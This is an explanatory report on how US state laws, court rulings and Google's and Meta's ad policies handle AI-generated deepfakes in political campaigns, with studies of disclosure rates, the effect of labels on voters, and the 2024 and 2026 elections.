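California went furthest but lost in court. In 2024 it passed AB 2839, which restricted materially deceptive election content from 120 days before an election to, in some cases, 60 days after it, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and X (formerly Twitter) joined the challenge.

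In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment and AB 2655 for conflicting with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A third California law, which requires political committees to label their own AI-made ads, was not part of the case.

If other courts follow the Section 230 ruling, a state can require a campaign to label its ad but can't require YouTube or Facebook to find the ads that campaigns fail to label. Google and Meta would still decide for themselves whether to look for those ads.

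Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, with a state legislator, Mary Franson. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it, because the law did not threaten Kohls, whose videos were obvious parody, and because Franson had waited too long to sue. The ruling left open whether the ban is constitutional. X sued Minnesota that April, citing the First Amendment and Section 230. A ban with no exception for labelled content is harder to defend than a disclosure rule, because requiring labels is an obvious and milder alternative.

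### Two videos under four sets of rules

The two campaign videos of spring 2023 came before all of these rules. The results would have differed had the rules been in force.

| | RNC video of an imagined second Biden term | DeSantis video with fake Trump and Fauci pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Disclosure if somebody pays to run it | Disclosure if somebody pays to run it; Google could still reject it as deceptive |
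| Meta | Disclosure if somebody pays to run it | Disclosure if somebody pays to run it |
| FEC's interpretation | No label; no violation | No label; probably no violation |
| New York's law | Arguable | Label, even on an unpaid post |

The companies would require disclosure for both videos, since both contain realistic scenes that never took place. The FEC would find no violation in either, because neither pretended to come from the other side. The RNC made this argument about the DeSantis campaign's pictures in its comment to the FEC, saying the campaign had not broken the law because it had not posed as Trump or claimed to act for him.

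Only New York's law distinguishes between the videos. The fake hugs appeared among real photographs as if they had happened, which is close to the standard case of materially deceptive media. The RNC's scenes were set in the future and carried a notice that AI had made them, so its lawyers could argue that no reasonable viewer would take them for real footage. If that argument failed, the notice would not have met the law's requirements, because "Built entirely with AI imagery" is not the wording New York prescribes. Associated Press (2023) reported that many viewers missed the small print.

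Whether a rule covers a video can depend on payment as well as content. New York's law applies to political communications with or without paid promotion, so it could cover the DeSantis video even as an ordinary post. A presidential campaign could not avoid the law by arguing that the video was "not an ad", though it might argue that federal campaign finance law overrides the state's.

### Whether state laws change what campaigns do

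The largest study of the question so far, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), found little sign that they do. It examined material from 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples as AI-generated, and an OpenAI model flagged 6.1% of about 105,000 images.

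The researchers found a disclosure on only one campaign website and on none of 505 X posts whose images the model had flagged.

To test the effect of state laws, the researchers compared candidates in a state before and after its law took effect, alongside candidates in other states in the same years. Across all offices, the difference in AI use was close to zero. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI where a law was in force, but candidates for state and municipal office did not, and the municipal sample included only 144 people. They warn that even the federal result does not show that the laws caused the change.

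A null result here is weaker evidence against the laws than it looks, because the study measured how much AI campaigns used, while most of the laws cover only deceptive AI and allow even that with a label. Even if a law worked perfectly and every campaign labelled every deepfake, the amount of AI used might not change. Most of the undisclosed material was probably legal, since nobody has to label a candidate's biography drafted by a chatbot. The image detector also made mistakes. In a check of 340 images, it agreed with earlier researchers' classifications 78% of the time, and most of its errors were missed AI images.

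The study also looked at no paid ads, only websites, X posts and emails, where Google's and Meta's disclosure rules do not apply. It therefore can't show whether those rules worked, but it does show how rarely campaigns voluntarily disclose their use of AI.

### The complaint against Bruce Blakeman

An ad in the 2026 race for governor tested New York's law more directly. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate, released a 43-second video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and the New York City mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park and have a conversation that makes both look bad. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that small text reading "paid for by Blakeman for New York" stays on the screen throughout, but the ad never mentions AI. Campaign finance law has long required ads to name their sponsor, while the requirement to disclose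 AI is newer.

In August the state Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, sent the Board of Elections a letter, first reported by City & State (2026), asking it to act against Blakeman's use of AI. Jacobs also objected that Blakeman was paying for the ads with public matching funds, which New York gives to qualifying candidates. The board declined to comment to Newsday.

Newsday found that many of the Blakeman campaign's videos with AI-generated people ended with a disclosure, though others had none. The campaign evidently knew how to label an ad. The likely defence of the park video is that it is parody. Its voiceover calls Hochul a "political delusion pill", in the style of a drug commercial, and the real Hochul would be unlikely to appear in an ad against herself. But Goldin says the video at first looks like a typical campaign ad, and a voter who scrolled past after ten seconds might not have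 realised it was a parody.

WSKG's *As Hochul posts AI images of herself* (2026) reported that Hochul had proposed a tougher law that January, which would ban AI in ads attacking opponents, while her office posted AI-generated images of her, including one as Rambo. The state still had only the disclosure requirement when Jacobs complained. Its Division of Election Law Enforcement, which oversees compliance, did not answer when Newsday asked whether it had ever investigated a violation.

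## What happened in 2024 and after

Google and Meta wrote their rules to prepare for a surge of deepfakes that many people expected in 2024. Researchers found very few in the United States that year, and the surge came two years later, during the 2026 midterms.

### How much there was to disclose

Two research centres at New York University (NYU) tried to collect every use of AI they could find in 2024 US campaigns, and collected 71. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes their method. The centres worked with AAPC, the political consultants' trade association, so that people making AI content could submit it themselves, and also took submissions from the public. Consultants submitted very few examples, perhaps because voters tend to dislike the technology, so NYU's research assistants did most of the collecting.

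Many of the 71 examples fell outside both companies' rules. The archive includes the robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice, a series of mostly satirical images that Donald Trump posted, a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a chatbot, and a political committee's deepfake attack ad that ran on X. The examples closest to what the rules cover came from small races, where some county and state campaigns disclosed the use of digital creation tools in their video ads on Meta.

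Other trackers also found few examples. Brennen and colleagues compared their archive with four others, by Wired, Rest of World, the German Marshall Fund and Purdue University. Three had fewer than 100 examples each. Purdue's had just under 500, but it went back to 2017 and included posts by ordinary users.

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). *Election Advertising on Meta, Google, and Snapchat in 2024* (Fowler, Floyd and colleagues, 2025) puts political advertising on Meta and Google alone at more than $1.3 billion over the same two years. Even if all of those AI ads had run on the two platforms, they would have accounted for less than one dollar in every 26,000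 spent there.

These counts include only what people noticed. A cloned voice-over that sounds normal does not get into an archive, and neither does a generated crowd in the background of a county commissioner's ad. But if a national campaign had spent millions on a deceptive deepfake, reporters and the other side's lawyers would have been looking at it within hours. The low figures are probably accurate for large, deceptive ads and much less reliable for small or subtle ones.

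In December 2024, Meta's Nick Clegg wrote that during that year's major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation rated by Meta's fact-checking partners. The fact-checkers chose which material to examine, and most of what they rated false had nothing to do with ads. Meta also generally exempted politicians' own posts and ads from fact-checking, so a candidate's deepfake of an opponent, the obvious case for a disclosure rule, would usually not have been counted.

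### The missing column

It is harder to establish whether advertisers obeyed the rules than how much AI they used. The declarations both companies collect from advertisers provide part of the answer, but outsiders could see these only one ad at a time.

Assistants at NYU went through political ads in Meta's Ad Library and Google's Ads Transparency Center, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created". They tried to speed this up by exporting the ads and searching for keywords, but the exported data left out the AI labels, and Facebook's public spreadsheet of political ads had no column for AI.

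The rest of the data was good enough for Fowler and colleagues to study the ads in detail. They downloaded the text of federal candidates' ads, transcribed the speech, used facial recognition to find the politicians, and trained software to sort the ads by purpose and subject. They could then estimate how many ads attacked an opponent or mentioned abortion. The fields they collected from Meta's library included the "Paid for by" disclaimer but no AI declaration.

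Brennen and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no field showing whether an ad used synthetic content. This would cost the companies almost nothing, since they already have the information. The field would show how many advertisers disclose but not how many fail to, because a search for labels finds only those who disclosed. Measuring compliance requires a separate list of AI-made ads, compiled by other means, to check against the labels.

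Neither company's public figures show how many ads it rejected for lacking an AI disclosure. Google's totals for 2024 cover identity checks, and Clegg's December account included no such number for Meta.

### A test of Meta's review in India

In May 2024, during India's general election, the campaign groups Ekō and India Civil Watch International tested Meta's ad review. They submitted 22 ads that combined inflammatory text with AI-manipulated images. Some called for violence against Muslims, and one called for the execution of an opposition leader. Meta approved 14 as submitted and three more after small changes. It rejected the other five for hate speech and violence. The groups withdrew the approved ads before anyone could see them.

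This was a serious failure, but mostly of Meta's rules on hate speech and incitement, since those ads would have been unacceptable even with an AI label.

Meta did not recognise the ads it approved in the test as political, even though many of them attacked parties and candidates, so it never applied its disclosure rule to them. A buyer who hides that an ad is political avoids the identity check, the funding disclaimer and the AI question.

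A US campaign, by contrast, has usually passed the identity check already and has good reason to declare its ads as political, because they carry its name. To cheat, it would have to answer the AI question falsely. The Indian test did not measure how often Meta would catch false answers, and it did not involve Google.

### What labels do to viewers

Even if every advertiser complied, voters would benefit only if they noticed the labels and drew sensible conclusions from them. The experiments so far give campaigns a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

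In 2024 NYU's Center on Technology Policy asked more than 1,000 people to watch political ads by fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers and some without. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which quotes The Washington Post, participants then rated how trustworthy the candidates were, how likely they would be to vote for them and how truthful the ads were. Participants found candidates "less trustworthy and less appealing" when the ads had disclaimers. Scott Babwah Brennen, the center's director, told Marketplace in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI."

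On attack ads, the label hurt the candidate who ran the ad more than the one it attacked. That is a good result if the ad is a deepfake, but the penalty also applied to harmless uses of AI. A campaign that generates a picture of a school can expect to lose support by disclosing it, as can a campaign that invents an opponent's confession. The campaign with the school picture can easily use a stock photograph instead, while the one with the fake confession has much more to gain from not disclosing and a fair chance of not being caught. Participants still wanted labels on any political ad that used AI.

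Because the candidates in the experiment were invented, participants had only the ad to judge them by, so the label could have a large effect. Most voters already have firm views on a presidential nominee, and a line of small text is unlikely to shift them much. An unknown candidate for a state legislature is more like the candidates in the experiment.

A later experiment by AAPC's foundation supports NYU's main result. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes the design. The researchers made two versions of an ad for a mayoral candidate from the same script, one without AI and one that used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

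Approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI. Viewers also paid closer attention from then on. The words alone lowered trust, so the drop cannot have come from viewers noticing something odd in the footage.

AAPC's members make political ads and would rather not label them, which is a reason for some caution. The wording also matters. "Manipulated" sounds like an accusation, and New York's law requires the same word. Meta's "Digitally created" and the phrase Google suggests for audio, "This audio was computer generated", are milder and might hurt a campaign less.

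Labels in large type measurably reduced trust, but many viewers did not notice labels in small type. Campaigns that have to disclose will therefore prefer the smallest text the rule permits, which supports Google's decision to generate the label itself in its main video formats. The finding also suggests that Meta's label did campaigns little damage in 2024, because few people saw a label that appeared only after they clicked on the ad.

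Voters' attitudes help explain why even harmless uses of AI carry a penalty. In a poll that AAPC's foundation released in October 2026, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Greenwood reported that 84% also objected to a campaign using AI to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate, which the candidate might not consider false if they had approved every word.

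### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project began publishing counts of AI-made ads in May 2026 in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated them in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood reported the October figures, which run to 11 October.

| Count published | Ads identified | Spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
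| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to Deck (2026), who cited an article by the journalism institute Poynter. Groups affiliated with the Republicans placed 90% of the ads.

That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Wesleyan described its AI tracking in May 2026 as a new line of analysis, so some of the increase must come from better searching. But better searching can't account for most of it, because 20 of the 33 ads in the May count first ran in April or later.

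Better tools are a more likely explanation than disclosure rules for why campaigns used AI more in 2026 than in 2024. Google's rule was essentially the same in both elections, and so was Meta's until 2026. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) reports a further explanation from Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, who says campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about how their own voters will react. Ridout thinks Republicans moved first because their voters were more favourable to AI.

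The October figure does not measure compliance, so it does not prove that 73% of these advertisers broke the rules.

Wesleyan's list covers ads on broadcast television, connected-TV streaming and online platforms, including Snapchat and X as well as Google and Meta. Google's and Meta's rules do not apply to ads on local television stations. In the last months of the 2024 presidential race, television and radio received 78% of what Donald Trump spent on television, radio, Google and Meta, and 58% of what Kamala Harris spent, according to Fowler and colleagues. If spending on AI-made ads followed a similar pattern in 2026, most of the $137 million went to places where neither company's rules applied.

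Wesleyan's coders judged disclosure by whether an ad had a disclaimer stating that it used AI. A YouTube ad without that text could be listed as undisclosed even if Google had added a label. To find out how many of the 220 ads complied, somebody would have to look up each one that ran on YouTube or Facebook and see whether the platform had labelled it.

The fall from 48% to 27% is also hard to interpret because of how Wesleyan found its ads. It followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and had its staff watch for AI visuals. The disclaimer search turned up labelled ads, and in May the staff had only just begun their own review, so the early list leaned towards labelled ads. As the staff flagged more unlabelled ads, the labelled share was bound to drop.

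Even so, the list grew by 56 ads between the September and October counts, and only about nine of those had a disclaimer, judging by the percentages. The share of all AI-made ads with a disclaimer is probably even lower, because ads with subtle AI and no disclaimer are the hardest to find. In September, ads without a disclaimer also accounted for 78% of the spending, so better-funded ads were less likely to have one.

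Some of the ads on the list would hardly fool anyone. In Maine, one showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Others showed opponents saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign released an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico complained that Paxton's side was "lying about a candidate in this race".

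Paxton had used a disclaimer before. In February, during the Republican primary, he posted an AI-generated video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the disclaimer came at the end. A viewer who stopped halfway would have had only the stiff movements and the faceless people in the background as signs that the video was AI-generated.

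Ridout doubts that recognising a fake is enough to protect a voter from it. People may know that a clip is AI-made and still absorb its claim, or they may give up trying to work out what is true. A label only partly solves the first problem, because viewers learn from it that the footage is artificial but not whether its accusation is accurate. Talarico's real views on gender and religion are on record, but a "Digitally created" notice does not help viewers find them.

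### Leaving the EU

Google and Meta both stopped selling political ads in the European Union by October 2025, when most of EU Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, began to apply. Google had announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025.

The reason was the regulation's rules on transparency and targeting, not AI. The regulation requires a notice with each political ad that shows who paid for it, how much they paid, which election it concerns and whether the advertiser targeted it at particular people. Advertisers can use personal data for targeting only with a person's explicit consent. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 6% of their annual turnover.

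Google objected mainly to the definition of a political ad, which covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections. It said it could not reliably identify such a wide range of ads and lacked dependable data on local and regional elections across 27 countries. The complaint is consistent with Google's own category, which leaves out issue ads. Meta already had a category for social issues, so it could not make that argument as easily. It called the requirements unworkable and focused more on the limits on targeting.

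European politicians can still post AI-generated videos on Facebook and YouTube without paying. The ban on political ads also still requires detection, because Google and Meta now have to recognise a political ad to refuse it, and Meta failed to recognise most of the ads in the Indian test as political.
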